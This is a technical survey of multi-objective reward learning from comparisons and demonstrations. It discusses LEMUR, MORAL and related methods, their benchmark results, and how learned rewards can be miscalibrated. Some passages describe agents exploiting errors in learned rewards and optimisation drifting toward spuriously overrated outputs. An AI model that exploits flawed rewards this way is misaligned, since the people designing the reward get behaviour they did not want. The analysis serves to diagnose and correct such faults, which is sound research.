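$$\phi(\mathbf{u}) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i\, u_{(i)}, \qquad \alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_m .$$

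Equal weights would give the plain average, while putting all the weight on $u_{(1)}$ would give the max-min rule, which depends only on the worst-off person. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses this function because it favours Pareto-optimal solutions and more equal distributions, and treats identical people alike. The paper also assumes that everyone's returns count equally. For the taxi company, making this assumption is a policy decision about dispatchers and passengers.

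Fairness rules are sensitive to scale because it can determine who counts as worst off. Doubling the dispatcher's numbers would give fast driving a fair score of 8.00 and moderate driving 7.33, even though neither person's opinion had changed.

A designer also has to choose whether to apply the rule to the average returns over many trips (scalarised expected returns) or to each trip separately (expected scalarised returns). A car that drives fast on half its trips and gently on the rest gives average returns of 5.5 and 4.5, which have a fair score of 4.83, but the fair scores of the individual trips average only 3.83. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) aims to maximise the expected welfare of a run. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this can't guarantee fair treatment and that one must use the welfare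 of the expected returns instead. Using expected returns suits a passenger who rides every day, but not someone who rides once and gets a fast trip.

Siddique, Sinha and Cao combined the Gini function with learned rewards in *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Adikari and colleagues reimplemented this method as a baseline called FPbRL. It learns a reward vector from comparisons based on Gini welfare, keeps a running estimate of the return on each objective, and gives the largest weight to the objective with the lowest current estimate. It produces a single policy, so users who reject the built-in compromise have no alternative.

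### LEMUR, step by step

LEMUR keeps a separate learned reward for each teacher and trains several policies. It works as follows:

1. An agent explores without any task reward. It earns the logarithm of the distance from its current state to one of the nearest states already in its memory, so it looks for unfamiliar states. This lasts between 50,000 and 100,000 steps, depending on the task.
2. The algorithm draws pairs of 50-step segments from this exploration and a weight vector for each pair. The teacher says which segment is better under those weights.
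3. A separate network for each teacher learns from that teacher's answers alone. It predicts one number for each underlying component of the reward, such as speed or energy use, with the same weighted loss as Pb-MORL.
4. The algorithm combines each network's outputs into a single number, using weights that describe that teacher. The numbers for all teachers form the learned reward vector. The algorithm then relabels all stored transitions, as Pb-MORL does.
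5. Six policies train on the learned reward vector, each with its own weights over the teachers. They share one store of experience, so each policy can learn from what the others did.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat throughout training. The questions always come from the initial exploration, so the teachers never judge the policies their answers produce. The networks have to extrapolate from exploratory movements to a practised gait.

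The weights in steps 2 to 4 concern one teacher. Each teacher $j$ has a fixed profile $\boldsymbol{\omega}_j$, a weight vector over the underlying components, and the query weights in step 2 vary randomly around it. For a profile of (0.6, 0.4), the first query weight has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.09. This variation helps because answers under a single weight vector reveal only one combination of the components.

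The weights in step 5, $\mathbf{w}_i$, set how much each teacher counts for policy $i$. The algorithm spreads these weights out at the start and adjusts them during training; no teacher supplies them.

For a simulated hopping robot, the reward components are forward speed, jumping height and energy cost. Teacher A has the profile (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and Teacher B has (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). Suppose both networks predict the components (1.0, 0.2, −0.5) for some step. Teacher A's reward is then $0.8 + 0.02 - 0.05 = 0.77$, and Teacher B's is $0.3 + 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.30$. The learned reward vector is therefore (0.77, 0.30), which has two entries, one per teacher, although there are three components. A policy with weights (0.25, 0.75) over the teachers receives a reward of about 0.42 for this step.

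That policy behaves as though its weights on speed, height and energy were (0.425, 0.4, 0.175), a mixture of the two profiles. Policy weights can only produce behavior in the range between the profiles. On a simulated running robot, where the profiles are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the weight on speed always lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A new user who wanted a weight of 0.9 would need a new teacher, because LEMUR learns trade-offs between its existing teachers.

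### What the learner has to know in advance

LEMUR is not given the specified rewards, but it requires each teacher's profile, the weights behind every answer, and the number of underlying components. A scripted teacher has an exact profile because a researcher wrote it. A person would have to state theirs in numbers, which raises the problem of units again. Adikari and colleagues suggest that profiles can be approximate because the query weights are randomly spread.

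They also tested a variant on the running robot that doesn't use the profiles or the query weights. Each teacher gets three ordinary networks that predict a single reward, with no underlying components. This variant still learned policies that improved for both teachers, although the full version did better and varied less between runs. The variant is more practical for work with people because it only needs each answer to be labeled with the person who gave it.

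Drago and colleagues object that methods like LEMUR and Pb-MORL in effect reduce the task to single-objective problems, since every question has a definite answer under a given weighting or for a given objective. Their own model avoids this by allowing the answer "incomparable", but it also requires the number of objectives to be known. Finding the smallest number of objectives that explains a given set of such judgements is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

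Each separate network also needs its own set of answers, so the number of answers required grows with the number of people. Adikari and colleagues contrast LEMUR with variational preference learning, which trains one reward model for all users and infers the kind of user from a few answers. Variational preference learning personalises behaviour to one person at a time, whereas LEMUR searches for policies that several people could accept.

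### Results on four tasks

Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR on a lunar lander, the hopping and running robots, and a robot arm that closes a drawer. Each task had two scripted teachers, and each method ran with five random seeds. Apart from the oracle run, LEMUR came closest to satisfying both teachers on every task. The table compares the policy sets of LEMUR and Pb-MORL and includes standard deviations.

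| Task | Hypervolume, LEMUR | Hypervolume, Pb-MORL | Sparsity, LEMUR | Sparsity, Pb-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-LunarLander | 11,000 ± 350 | 10,900 ± 570 | 3.1 ± 2.7 | 4.1 ± 1.4 |
| MO-Hopper | 3.67 ± 0.28 million | 2.27 ± 0.03 million | 250 ± 6 | 1,068 ± 355 |
| MO-Cheetah | 48.6 ± 1.3 million | 49.0 ± 1.2 million | 3,002 ± 1,581 | 4,129 ± 2,826 |
| MO-MetaWorld (drawer) | 2.40 ± 0.97 million | 3.03 ± 2.25 million | 429 ± 423 | 3,814 ± 3,619 |

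LEMUR's hypervolume is clearly higher than Pb-MORL's only on MO-Hopper. On the other three tasks, the difference is within one standard deviation, and Pb-MORL has the higher average on two of them. LEMUR's average sparsity is lower on all four tasks, but the difference is clear only on MO-Hopper. Methods with similar hypervolumes can still differ in the compromises they offer. On MO-Cheetah, for example, LEMUR's best compromise had a Gini welfare of 4,886, compared with 3,313 for Pb-MORL's.

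Adikari and colleagues attribute Pb-MORL's weaker results to its single reward network, which has to average the two teachers' conflicting answers. This explanation is doubtful if the network is trained with the weights behind each answer. A single reward vector can then explain opposite answers under different weights, as in the earlier example of speed and safety, so pooled answers conflict only when the weights are missing. The cause of the gap on MO-Hopper therefore remains unclear.

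A single agent made no progress on any task, whether its reward was learned from all the teachers' pooled answers or was the average of the rewards learned from each teacher. Adikari and colleagues take this as evidence against combining conflicting feedback into one number. But the average of the two MO-Cheetah teachers' utilities weights speed and effort equally, and some of LEMUR's own policies train on almost the same mixture, with a weight of about 0.48 or 0.52 on speed. Averaging alone is therefore unlikely to explain the failure.

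In another experiment, they replaced LEMUR's weighted sums with the Gini function, so that all six policies trained on the same single number, and performance on MO-Cheetah was comparable. (The function sorted the teachers' rewards at each step, which is a stricter idea of fairness than comparing whole runs.) A single number was therefore enough when the rest of LEMUR was in place. The baselines more likely failed because they had only one policy and no shared experience. In ablations, which removed one part of LEMUR at a time, performance fell most without the shared store of experience.

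The fairness baseline, FPbRL, has a similar problem. It achieved reasonable returns on the drawer task but never closed the drawer, and it made no progress elsewhere. On the three robot tasks it used PPO, a training algorithm that discards old experience. LEMUR also learned far more slowly when Adikari and colleagues switched it to PPO, so these results don't show that fixing a fairness rule in advance is a bad idea.

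The scoring also favours methods with several policies, because each teacher's score comes from the policy that serves that teacher best. A method with a single policy has to satisfy both teachers at once. This measure is sensible if each person can have her own robot, but people who share a robot need one policy that both accept.

### Noise, fewer questions and more teachers

Most of the ablations use MO-Cheetah. When Adikari and colleagues flipped up to 15% of the answers at random, their method still performed reasonably well, while Pb-MORL's performance fell. Random flips are a mild test because a person who misjudges how tiring a gait looks will make the same mistake every time.

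They also varied the number of questions from 260 to 5,200 per teacher. More questions helped, but 260 were enough for adequate policies. At ten seconds per answer, 260 questions would take a person about 43 minutes, while the default of 3,900 would take almost 11 hours. With 300 questions, longer segments led to better final policies. Choosing the pairs that the networks were most uncertain about helped only a little.

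LEMUR stayed close to the oracle run with three and four teachers. This shows that it can serve more people on MO-Cheetah, where the reward has only two components, speed and effort, and each additional teacher represents a different trade-off between them. Adikari and colleagues present the result as scaling to more objectives, but it is weak evidence about tasks with more than two.

LEMUR stayed within 10% of the oracle run for both teachers when their profiles were moved further apart, to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). This test was useful because the standard profiles are similar. Teachers with profiles of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) would disagree on only about 13% of pairs if differences between segments were equally likely to point in any direction. On MO-LunarLander, the two standard profiles differ only in which engine's fuel matters more.

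Training one policy per teacher and averaging the networks' parameters can produce a bad policy rather than a compromise, even when both original policies are good. On MO-Cheetah, an equal mixture of the two networks earned 820 for Teacher A and 498 for Teacher B, while a mixture of 80% of one network and 20% of the other earned about 2,400 and 1,500.

### Inferring rewards from what people do

Instead of asking people for judgements, a designer can watch them perform the task. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains the observed behaviour. A common version, maximum entropy, assumes that the demonstrator chooses the run $\tau$ with probability

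$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}},$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward and the sum covers every possible run. If there were only two possible runs, this would be the Bradley–Terry model. A demonstration therefore works like a comparison in which the chosen run competes against all the others at once.

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, fitting the weights is straightforward. Suppose a walker crosses four grass cells per trip on average, but the current weights predict 2.5. The algorithm raises the weight on grass and keeps adjusting until its predictions match the walker's behavior.

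*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) uses demonstrations to learn a reward vector with one component per demonstrator. For each demonstrator, a network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from an agent's, while the agent learns to imitate the demonstrator closely enough that the network can't distinguish them. The network's score for a state and action then becomes that demonstrator's reward. *MORAL* divides each reward by the return of the agent that imitates that demonstrator, to put the components on similar scales.

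MORAL then learns how to weigh the components. It starts with all weight vectors equally likely and trains an agent on their average. From the agent's recent runs, it picks the pair whose comparison should rule out the most weight vectors, whatever the answer. A judge compares the two runs, MORAL updates the probabilities using the Bradley–Terry model, and training continues with the new average.

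In one test, a MORAL agent on a 6 × 6 grid could spend time at a fire extinguisher or rescue six lost people. It had a specified reward for being at the extinguisher, but only 50 demonstrations to learn the rescues from. After 25 comparisons from a scripted judge, it saved 5.8 people on average and spent 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. An agent trained on a single reward learned from 1,000 comparisons saved 5.6 people but spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher. MORAL also had the specified reward and the demonstrations, so the comparison shows how much those helped.

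In a larger test, the agent had a specified reward for delivering packages. One demonstrator helped people, another cleaned tiles, and both avoided breaking vases. With 25 comparisons, MORAL usually matched the mix of deliveries, help and cleaning that the judge wanted. The judge looked only at proportions, so three deliveries, one person helped and one tile cleaned counted the same as nine, three and three. Peschl and colleagues also report that most of the policies were not dominated by others, which is better evidence of their quality.

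Learning from demonstrations had an advantage in protecting vases. When the agent used only the two learned rewards, it learned to break fewer vases even with a judge scripted to prefer runs with more broken ones. Both learned rewards penalised broken vases, so any sum of them with non-negative weights did too. The specified delivery reward ignored vases, so in the main test the agent broke more of them as the weight on deliveries rose.

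MORAL still relies on one judge to settle the trade-off between demonstrators, and it is less robust to that judge's mistakes than LEMUR is to noisy answers. When 10% of the judge's answers were replaced with random ones, MORAL matched the judge's wishes noticeably less well. MORAL's learned rewards also stay fixed after the demonstrations, which is a likely reason for its late decline on MO-Hopper in Adikari and colleagues' tests.

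### Combining policies instead of rewards

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, study a reward vector in which one component is hidden. In the video game Pac-Man, the agent sees the ordinary score, which includes 200 points for eating a ghost. It also has 100 demonstrations by a player who avoids eating ghosts. (A program generated them by playing with a large penalty for ghosts and making a random move 3% of the time.)

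Inverse reinforcement learning correctly inferred a large negative weight on eating ghosts. But its four features already included the number of ghosts eaten, so it only had to learn four weights. It would have missed a rule about anything outside those features, just as weights over known rewards can't express a preference for a quiet robot if none of those rewards measures noise.

Noothigattu and colleagues then trained one policy on the game score and another on the inferred reward. The first averaged 1,676 points. The second averaged 1,269 points, close to the maximum of 1,370 possible without eating ghosts, and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. An orchestrator chooses which policy to follow at each step. It learns from a mixture of the two rewards, in which $\lambda$ is the weight on the inferred reward.

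They could also have mixed the demonstrations with recordings of high-scoring play, which corresponds to pooling, or added the two rewards together, which corresponds to averaging. They preferred to switch between policies because an observer can then see which policy is in control. At moderate values of $\lambda$, the orchestrator followed the score policy until a ghost became edible and the cautious policy until the danger of eating one had passed. Peschl and colleagues point out that switching is limited to the actions that existing policies suggest, while MORAL can learn a new Pareto-optimal policy from combined rewards.

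The weight gave the user little control, because the agent ate many ghosts up to $\lambda = 0.215$ and almost none above 0.22. This resembles the sudden jump between treasures on the original treasure map.

### When nobody knows who gave which demonstration

MORAL needs separate demonstrations for each person. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement in a small test. Its method, MOCI, received 20 unlabelled paths across a 6 × 6 grid, half from a simulated walker that prefers grass and half from one that prefers rocks. Neither walker could enter water. MOCI had to infer both sets of weights and the forbidden cells.

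It alternates between sorting the paths and updating the weights. If a path has a probability of 0.02 under the grass-lover's current weights and 0.005 under the rock-lover's, and both types are equally common, the path counts 80% towards the grass-lover's new weights and 20% towards the rock-lover's. MOCI then looks for cells that no one visited. Banning such a cell makes the observed paths more probable, because it removes competing paths from the sum in the denominator. If the gain is large enough, MOCI treats the cell as forbidden.

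MOCI separated the two types and found the water. It also marked as forbidden some ordinary cells that neither walker had reason to visit. More varied paths would help, but an unvisited cell will always be ambiguous, because the walkers may have been unable to enter it, forbidden to enter it, or not interested in it. The method also assumes that the features and movement rules are known, so like the Pac-Man study, it infers weights over a given description of the task.

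*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses the name "multi-objective inverse reinforcement learning" for learning from comparisons. It assumes that a judge compares policies by a weighted sum but doesn't reveal the weights. If the weights could change freely between answers, the learner could infer very little from an answer, because when neither of two policies dominates the other, each is better under some choice of weights. The learner therefore has to assume that the weights are stable or find out who is answering.

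### What demonstrations assume about the demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally or makes mistakes in a known pattern. Suppose a battery operator discharges the battery on 70% of evenings and buys electricity on the other 30%, under identical conditions. If he acts optimally, both actions are equally good, since he would never choose a worse one. If his mistakes follow the maximum entropy model, discharging is better by $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. The inferred rewards therefore depend on which assumption is used, and the data can't show which is right.

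Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, propose a more cautious approach. Given a stated limit on how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible return, the algorithm keeps every reward function consistent with that limit. Suppose the operator's two rewards are non-negative and sum to one, and he falls short by at most 0.2. The reward for discharging can then be anything from about 0.36 to 0.83, so his behaviour isn't enough to determine which action is better.

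Each new demonstrator can only narrow the range of possible reward functions. Kim and colleagues prove that enough varied demonstrators can make this range small even if none is close to optimal, but they assume that all demonstrators share one true reward. If two people weigh cost and wear differently, this assumption fails, and the method could rule out both of their rewards. Even if all demonstrators share a reward, a function that gives every action the same value always remains possible, so the algorithm needs another rule for choosing among the candidates.

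Multi-objective methods for learning rewards from demonstrations usually also assume a weighted sum. The submarine operator whose battery lasts ten steps always fetches the treasure worth 16, but no weights on treasure and time make that the best choice. A more flexible reward could fit this behaviour by favouring that treasure's location, but it would be useless on a different map.

Demonstrations are the better source when good behaviour is easy to perform but rarely occurs by chance. Peschl and colleagues found that a reward learned from comparisons alone often failed to account for the vases, probably because the agent seldom produced a run with few broken vases for the judge to prefer. Demonstrations also capture habits that people don't think to mention. Noothigattu and colleagues add that people may be good at showing what to avoid even if they are not good at the rest of the task,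 which is a reason to combine their demonstrations with a specified reward where one exists.

Comparisons work better than demonstrations when people can recognise good behaviour but can't produce it, as with a four-legged robot's gait. They also let the designer ask about situations that never come up in practice. If an operator's records show that he never discharges 50 kWh in one step, he may be protecting the battery or may never have needed that much. A battery engineer can settle the question by comparing a run that includes such a discharge with one that doesn't.

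## Checking what the learned rewards leave undetermined

A reward network can reproduce every answer a teacher gave and still lead to the wrong policies. Comparisons and demonstrations leave some properties of a reward vector undetermined, and more answers of the same kind won't determine them, so a designer needs separate checks. She also has to deal with ordinary prediction errors, because an agent that trains on learned rewards tends to exploit those errors.

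Three policies for a running robot, with speed and energy saving as the objectives, can illustrate most of the problems. Policy A is fast, with a true vector return of (10, 2). Policy B is balanced, with (7, 7), and policy C is frugal, with (2, 10). None of them dominates another. With equal weights, B scores 7 and the others 6, and B stays best for any speed weight between 0.375 and 0.625. The table shows the returns a designer would see in three cases: the energy component is three times too large, the speed component also includes 0.8 times the energy component, or the learned components are the utilities of two similar teachers.

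| Policy | True return | Energy tripled | Speed absorbs 0.8 of energy | Two similar teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 2) | (10, 6) | (11.6, 2) | (6.8, 5.2) |
| B | (7, 7) | (7, 21) | (12.6, 7) | (7, 7) |
| C | (2, 10) | (2, 30) | (10, 10) | (5.2, 6.8) |

### A component on the wrong scale

Tripling the energy component leaves the same policies on the front, because their order on each objective doesn't change. But it changes what the weights mean. At equal weights, C now scores 16, B 14 and A 8, so a user who wants an even balance gets C, the slowest robot. To get B, she has to set the weights to (0.75, 0.25), where B scores 10.5 and the others score 9.

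Training can also miss a policy. Suppose the designer trains three policies, with speed weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. Correct rewards would give her C, B and A. With the energy component tripled, she gets C, C and A, and misses B.

The scale of the learned rewards comes from how consistently the teacher answers, since the Bradley–Terry model treats more reliable choices as larger differences. An engineer who reads energy use from a meter will answer more consistently than one who judges speed from a short clip, so the energy component comes out larger. A scripted teacher that never makes mistakes doesn't determine a scale. As the predicted difference for a correctly ranked pair grows from 1 to 3, the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.05, and it keeps falling after that, so the scale depends on how long the network trains. Separate questions about each objective don't fix the ratio between the components,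 but questions under several stated weight vectors do. They leave only a common factor undetermined, which doesn't change any weighted ranking.

A designer should suspect this fault if policies trained on evenly spaced weights bunch at one end of the front. To check, the designer can ask a user who says she values both objectives equally to find two policies she likes equally well. With the true returns, the user would be indifferent between A and C. If the learned returns for A and C are (10, 6) and (2, 30), the energy component must be multiplied by a factor $k$ such that $10 + 6k = 2 + 30k$, so $k = 1/3$. The correction is only as reliable as the user's judgement, and it defines "equal weights" by her idea of a fair exchange.

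Dividing each component by its range needs no such judgement, and it happens to work here because both true ranges are 8. If the designer had trained only A and B, however, the two policies would differ by exactly one unit on each objective after the division, and they would tie at equal weights whatever their true returns. Kim and colleagues remove the arbitrary scale from their inferred rewards by requiring them to sum to one over all states and actions, but this doesn't determine how much energy a unit of speed is worth. The designer can avoid the problem by letting users choose among policies they have watched, if she trained with enough weight vectors to find B.

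### One component that absorbs part of another

A teacher who compares runs for speed may favour the ones that look effortless. If the learned speed component therefore includes 0.8 times the energy component, B dominates A, and a designer who discards dominated policies will discard A, the policy that gives her the fastest robot. The same happens for any factor of 0.6 or more. At 0.8, no choice of weights on the learned components makes A the better policy, because even putting all the weight on learned speed amounts to true weights of about (0.56, 0.44) on speed and energy, and A needs a speed weight above 0.625.

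The usual symptom of one learned component leaking into another is that a user who asks for speed alone gets a robot that is visibly not the fastest available. A strong correlation between two components is weak evidence of a leak, since some objectives, such as saving fuel and cutting emissions, do go together. It is better to compare runs that are equal on one objective and differ on the other. If two runs have the same measured speed, but one is 5 higher in energy saving and 4 higher in learned speed, the leak is 4/5, or 0.8. The designer can correct this by subtracting 0.8 times the energy component from the speed component, which restores A's speed value of 10.

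This correction assumes that the energy component is clean and that the leak is the same in every state. It also requires an independent measurement of speed, which the designer could use as the reward instead. For objectives she can't measure directly, she can change what the teacher sees. For example, a dot moving along a line shows how fast a robot runs but not how much effort it makes. Such a display is harder to find for comfort or hygiene.

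A leak can also be negative, for instance if the teacher takes visible effort as a sign of speed. B dominates a fourth policy, D, whose true return is (6, 3). If the learned speed component equals the true one minus 0.8 times the energy component, the learned returns are (3.6, 3) for D, (1.4, 7) for B and (8.4, 2) for A, so D appears to belong on the front. Negative leaks can therefore add bad policies to the front, while positive leaks can only remove good ones.

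### Teachers who are too alike

The last column of the table uses the profiles of LEMUR's two standard teachers on MO-Cheetah, (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). In that column, B dominates both A and C, even though the learned utilities contain no errors.

The policies that remain are at least good ones. If every teacher gives every objective a positive weight, all policies on the front of the teachers' utilities also lie on the original front. To prove this, suppose that a policy $\pi$ is not on the original front. Then some policy $\pi'$ is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For teacher $j$, with profile $\boldsymbol{\omega}_j$, the difference in utility is

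$$\boldsymbol{\omega}_j\cdot(\mathbf{G}^{\pi'}-\mathbf{G}^{\pi}) = \sum_k \omega_{jk}\,(G^{\pi'}_k-G^{\pi}_k) > 0,$$

because no term in the sum is negative and at least one is positive. Every teacher therefore prefers $\pi'$, so $\pi$ is not on the front of the teachers' utilities either. The result still holds if some weights are zero, as long as each objective has a positive weight from at least one teacher. It also covers positive leaks, since a component with a leak is a weighted sum of the objectives too.

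The reverse is false, as the loss of A and C shows. A remains only if some teacher's speed weight is above 0.625. With profiles of (0.65, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.65), the utilities are (7.2, 4.8) for A, (7, 7) for B and (4.8, 7.2) for C, so all three policies remain.

Losing A does no harm if the two teachers are the robot's only users, because both like B best. But a courier with a speed weight of 0.8 would score A at 8.4 and B at 7, and the designer could not offer him A.

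An oracle run won't reveal this problem. Adikari and colleagues train their oracle on the teachers' true utilities, so it may ignore A and C for the same reason. They also tested LEMUR with two teachers who nearly agreed, and its final returns came close to the oracle's after a slightly slower start. This is good evidence that LEMUR learned what those teachers wanted, but it doesn't show how much of the original front the policies cover.

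A more useful check is to give both teachers the same pairs and count how often they disagree. If they rarely disagree, the designer can look for a teacher with stronger priorities or ask the existing teachers about each objective separately. However, adding a teacher requires another full set of answers, and asking about each objective separately reintroduces the problem of scale.

### Constants that equal-length segments can't reveal

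Suppose a network's reward predictions are too high by 5 at every step. When a teacher compares two seven-step segments, both predicted totals are too high by 35, so their difference and the predicted answer stay the same. Comparisons of equally long segments therefore can't determine this constant. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning can't determine it either if all possible runs have the same length, because the constant multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator of each run's probability by the same factor.

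The constant doesn't affect which policy is best in the battery task if every episode lasts 50 steps, since it adds the same amount to every policy's return. It matters when policies can end an episode at different times. In Deep Sea Treasure, the time reward is −1 at every step, so the whole objective is a constant. Any two full segments of seven steps take equally long, so the network could predict −1, 0 or +1 per step and fit the answers about time equally well. If it predicts 0, the treasure worth 124 dominates all the others, and the front shrinks from ten points to one. If it predicts +1, the submarine earns more time reward by delaying every treasure.

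The time objective becomes visible when a segment ends early. Mu and colleagues used a segment length of 7 on this task. A segment that reaches a treasure on its third step has a time total of −3, compared with −7 for a full segment, so a teacher who judges time prefers the shorter one. Their method about matched the oracle run's expected utility, so some of their segments presumably ended at a treasure. Code that fills short segments with steps from the next episode would lose this information.

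In theory, the right comparisons determine the constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that noisy comparisons of arbitrary fragments determine the whole reward function, except for transitions that can't occur. These include comparisons between a single step and an empty fragment, in which nothing happens. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring the step equal its reward, including the constant, so a teacher would choose a step with a reward of −1 over nothing 27% of the time. But the theorem assumes that the answer frequencies are known exactly, and few people could say whether one step of a robot's gait is better than nothing.

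Noiseless answers leave more of the reward undetermined because they show only how segments rank. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) constructs small tasks with segments of one or two steps, in which a reward function fits every noiseless comparison with the lowest possible loss, but the best policy under that function conflicts with the true best policy. A low loss on held-out comparisons is therefore not a sufficient check.

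Typical symptoms of a wrong constant are stalling and ending episodes as soon as possible. The designer can look for them by plotting learned returns against episode length. A wrong constant may explain why LEMUR reached 81–87% of the oracle's return on MO-Hopper but matched or slightly exceeded the oracle on MO-Cheetah, though nobody has tested this. The usual simulator ends an episode when the hopper falls but has no such rule for the cheetah, and LEMUR's 50-step segments can't determine the constant.

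Comparing segments of different lengths can reveal the unknown constant in a learned reward. However, people may judge a three-second clip against a seven-second clip by how good each looks per second, and then their answers won't reveal it. The designer can also pick a state whose true reward is known to be zero, such as a parked robot that uses no energy, and subtract the network's prediction there from all its predictions. This works for energy use but is harder to do for comfort, because a parked car has no obvious comfort score.

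### Answers under too few weights

If a teacher compares runs only at equal weights, the answers depend only on the weighted returns, which are 6, 7 and 6 for A, B and C. The vector returns (2, 10), (7, 7) and (10, 2) would fit just as well. A network that learned these would predict every answer correctly, but a user who asked for speed would get C, the slow robot. Returns of (6, 6), (7, 7) and (6, 6) would also fit, but would remove A and C from the front.

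As the speed and safety example showed, answers under a second weight vector rule out both mistakes, but only if the two vectors are far enough apart. Suppose a network's weighted total for a run is 0.1 too low at a speed weight of 0.5 and 0.1 too high at 0.7. The error rises by 0.1 for every 0.1 of speed weight, so the energy total (speed weight 0) is 0.6 too low and the speed total (speed weight 1) is 0.4 too high. LEMUR's query weights typically span a range about this narrow, and Adikari and colleagues acknowledge that these queries identify the components only near each teacher's profile. This would be a problem for a designer who reused the components for someone with different priorities, but not for LEMUR, which uses only the combination that matches the profile.

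One way to check is to test the network on answers that were kept out of training and that the teacher gave under extreme weights, ideally with all the weight on one objective. If the network predicts answers well for weights near the profile but little better than chance for extreme weights, it hasn't learned the separate reward components. Using a wider range of weights in the queries helps, as long as the teacher can apply them.

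This check is still needed even with theoretical guarantees about identifying a teacher's priorities. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* calls a set of weight vectors identifiable if every estimated direction lies within a small angle of a true one. The required number of comparisons grows with the number of objectives and with the inverse square of the angle, so halving the angle takes four times as many comparisons. But the definition doesn't require an estimate to cover all the true directions, so an estimate consisting of one correct direction would satisfy it.

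Questions without stated weights leave even more undetermined. In the model proposed by Drago and colleagues, where teachers may answer "incomparable", the probability of each answer depends only on the sum and spread of the differences between two runs' returns. With two objectives, differences of (2, −1) and (−1, 2) give the same answer probabilities, so the learner can't tell which component is which. With three, it can also misjudge whether one run dominates another. Suppose a learner replaces each of a run's three returns by two thirds of their total minus the original return. The sum and spread of the differences stay the same for every pair of runs, so the answer probabilities don't change. But a run that was better by 3 on one objective and equal on the others now differs by (−1, 2, 2), which makes a clear improvement look like a trade-off. A few questions about single objectives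 can correct this mistake, but more answers of the same kind can't.

### How much small errors can cost

Even if the scale and constants are right and the components are separate, the network's predictions will contain errors. If they are small everywhere, the damage is limited. Let $e$ be the largest error in any component at any state and action. Since the weights sum to one, the weighted reward is also off by at most $e$ per step. Over an endless run, the discounted errors add up to at most

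$$e + \gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \dots = \frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

Now let $J$ be the true weighted return and $\hat{J}$ the learned one. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest $J$, and $\hat{\pi}$ the policy with the highest $\hat{J}$. Then

$$J(\pi^*) \;\leq\; \hat{J}(\pi^*) + \frac{e}{1-\gamma} \;\leq\; \hat{J}(\hat{\pi}) + \frac{e}{1-\gamma} \;\leq\; J(\hat{\pi}) + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first and last steps use the bound on the error, and the middle step holds because $\hat{\pi}$ is best under the learned rewards. Training on the learned rewards therefore lowers the true return by at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$. With an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the loss is at most $0.02/0.01 = 2$. This is small compared with the highest possible return, which is 100 if true rewards lie between 0 and 1.

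For the running robot, errors of this size could change each policy's return by at most 1 on each objective. A scores 3 more than B on speed, and C scores 3 more than B on saving energy, so all three policies stay on the front. At equal weights, B leads by 1, so the learned rewards could rank A or C first. Choosing either one instead of B would lower the true weighted return by 1.

The bound requires a limit on the largest error, but a designer can usually measure errors only on the data she has. A network that is exactly right on 99% of recorded steps and too high by 1 on the rest also has an average error of 0.01. But with a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that stays in the overrated states gains $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ in learned return, so a worthless policy could appear as good as the best possible one.

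*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example. A generator produces two common outputs 49% of the time each, with true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and a third output 2% of the time, with a true acceptability of 0.4. The learned reward correctly ranks the first common output above the second, so it correlates with the truth on typical data. But a spurious term makes it score the rare output highest, so strong optimisation moves the generator towards that output. For rewards learned from demonstrations, Kim and colleagues construct datasets that constrain the reward as tightly as one likes, yet two standard estimators still learn rewards that score the truly optimal behaviour below some other behaviour by at least a fixed amount.

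### What accuracy scores can miss

Adikari and colleagues checked their learned rewards against the teachers' true utilities mainly with two scores, each with a maximum of 1. A rank correlation measures how well the network orders individual steps, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient does the same for whole runs.

| Task | What is ranked | LEMUR | Pb-MORL | FPbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-Hopper | steps | 0.945 | 0.512 | 0.648 |
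| MO-Hopper | whole runs | 0.856 | 0.343 | 0.933 |
| MO-Cheetah | steps | 0.710 | 0.701 | 0.512 |
| MO-Cheetah | whole runs | 0.898 | 0.903 | 0.633 |
| MO-MetaWorld | steps | 0.520 | 0.231 | 0.085 |
| MO-MetaWorld | whole runs | 0.347 | 0.300 | 0.167 |

The scores help to explain Pb-MORL's low hypervolume on MO-Hopper. Pb-MORL used the same policy-training algorithm as LEMUR on this task, but its learned rewards were much less accurate, so its reward network is probably the cause. However, a method's scores don't always match the quality of its policies. FPbRL ranked whole runs on MO-Hopper better than LEMUR did, but its agent made no progress on the task. On MO-MetaWorld, LEMUR's scores were modest, but it came closest of the learned-reward methods to the oracle's success rate at closing the drawer.

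These scores also miss several of the faults above. They don't detect whether a reward has been multiplied by a positive number or had a constant added, because neither changes the order of the steps. They also can't detect a leak between the components, because they compare utilities.

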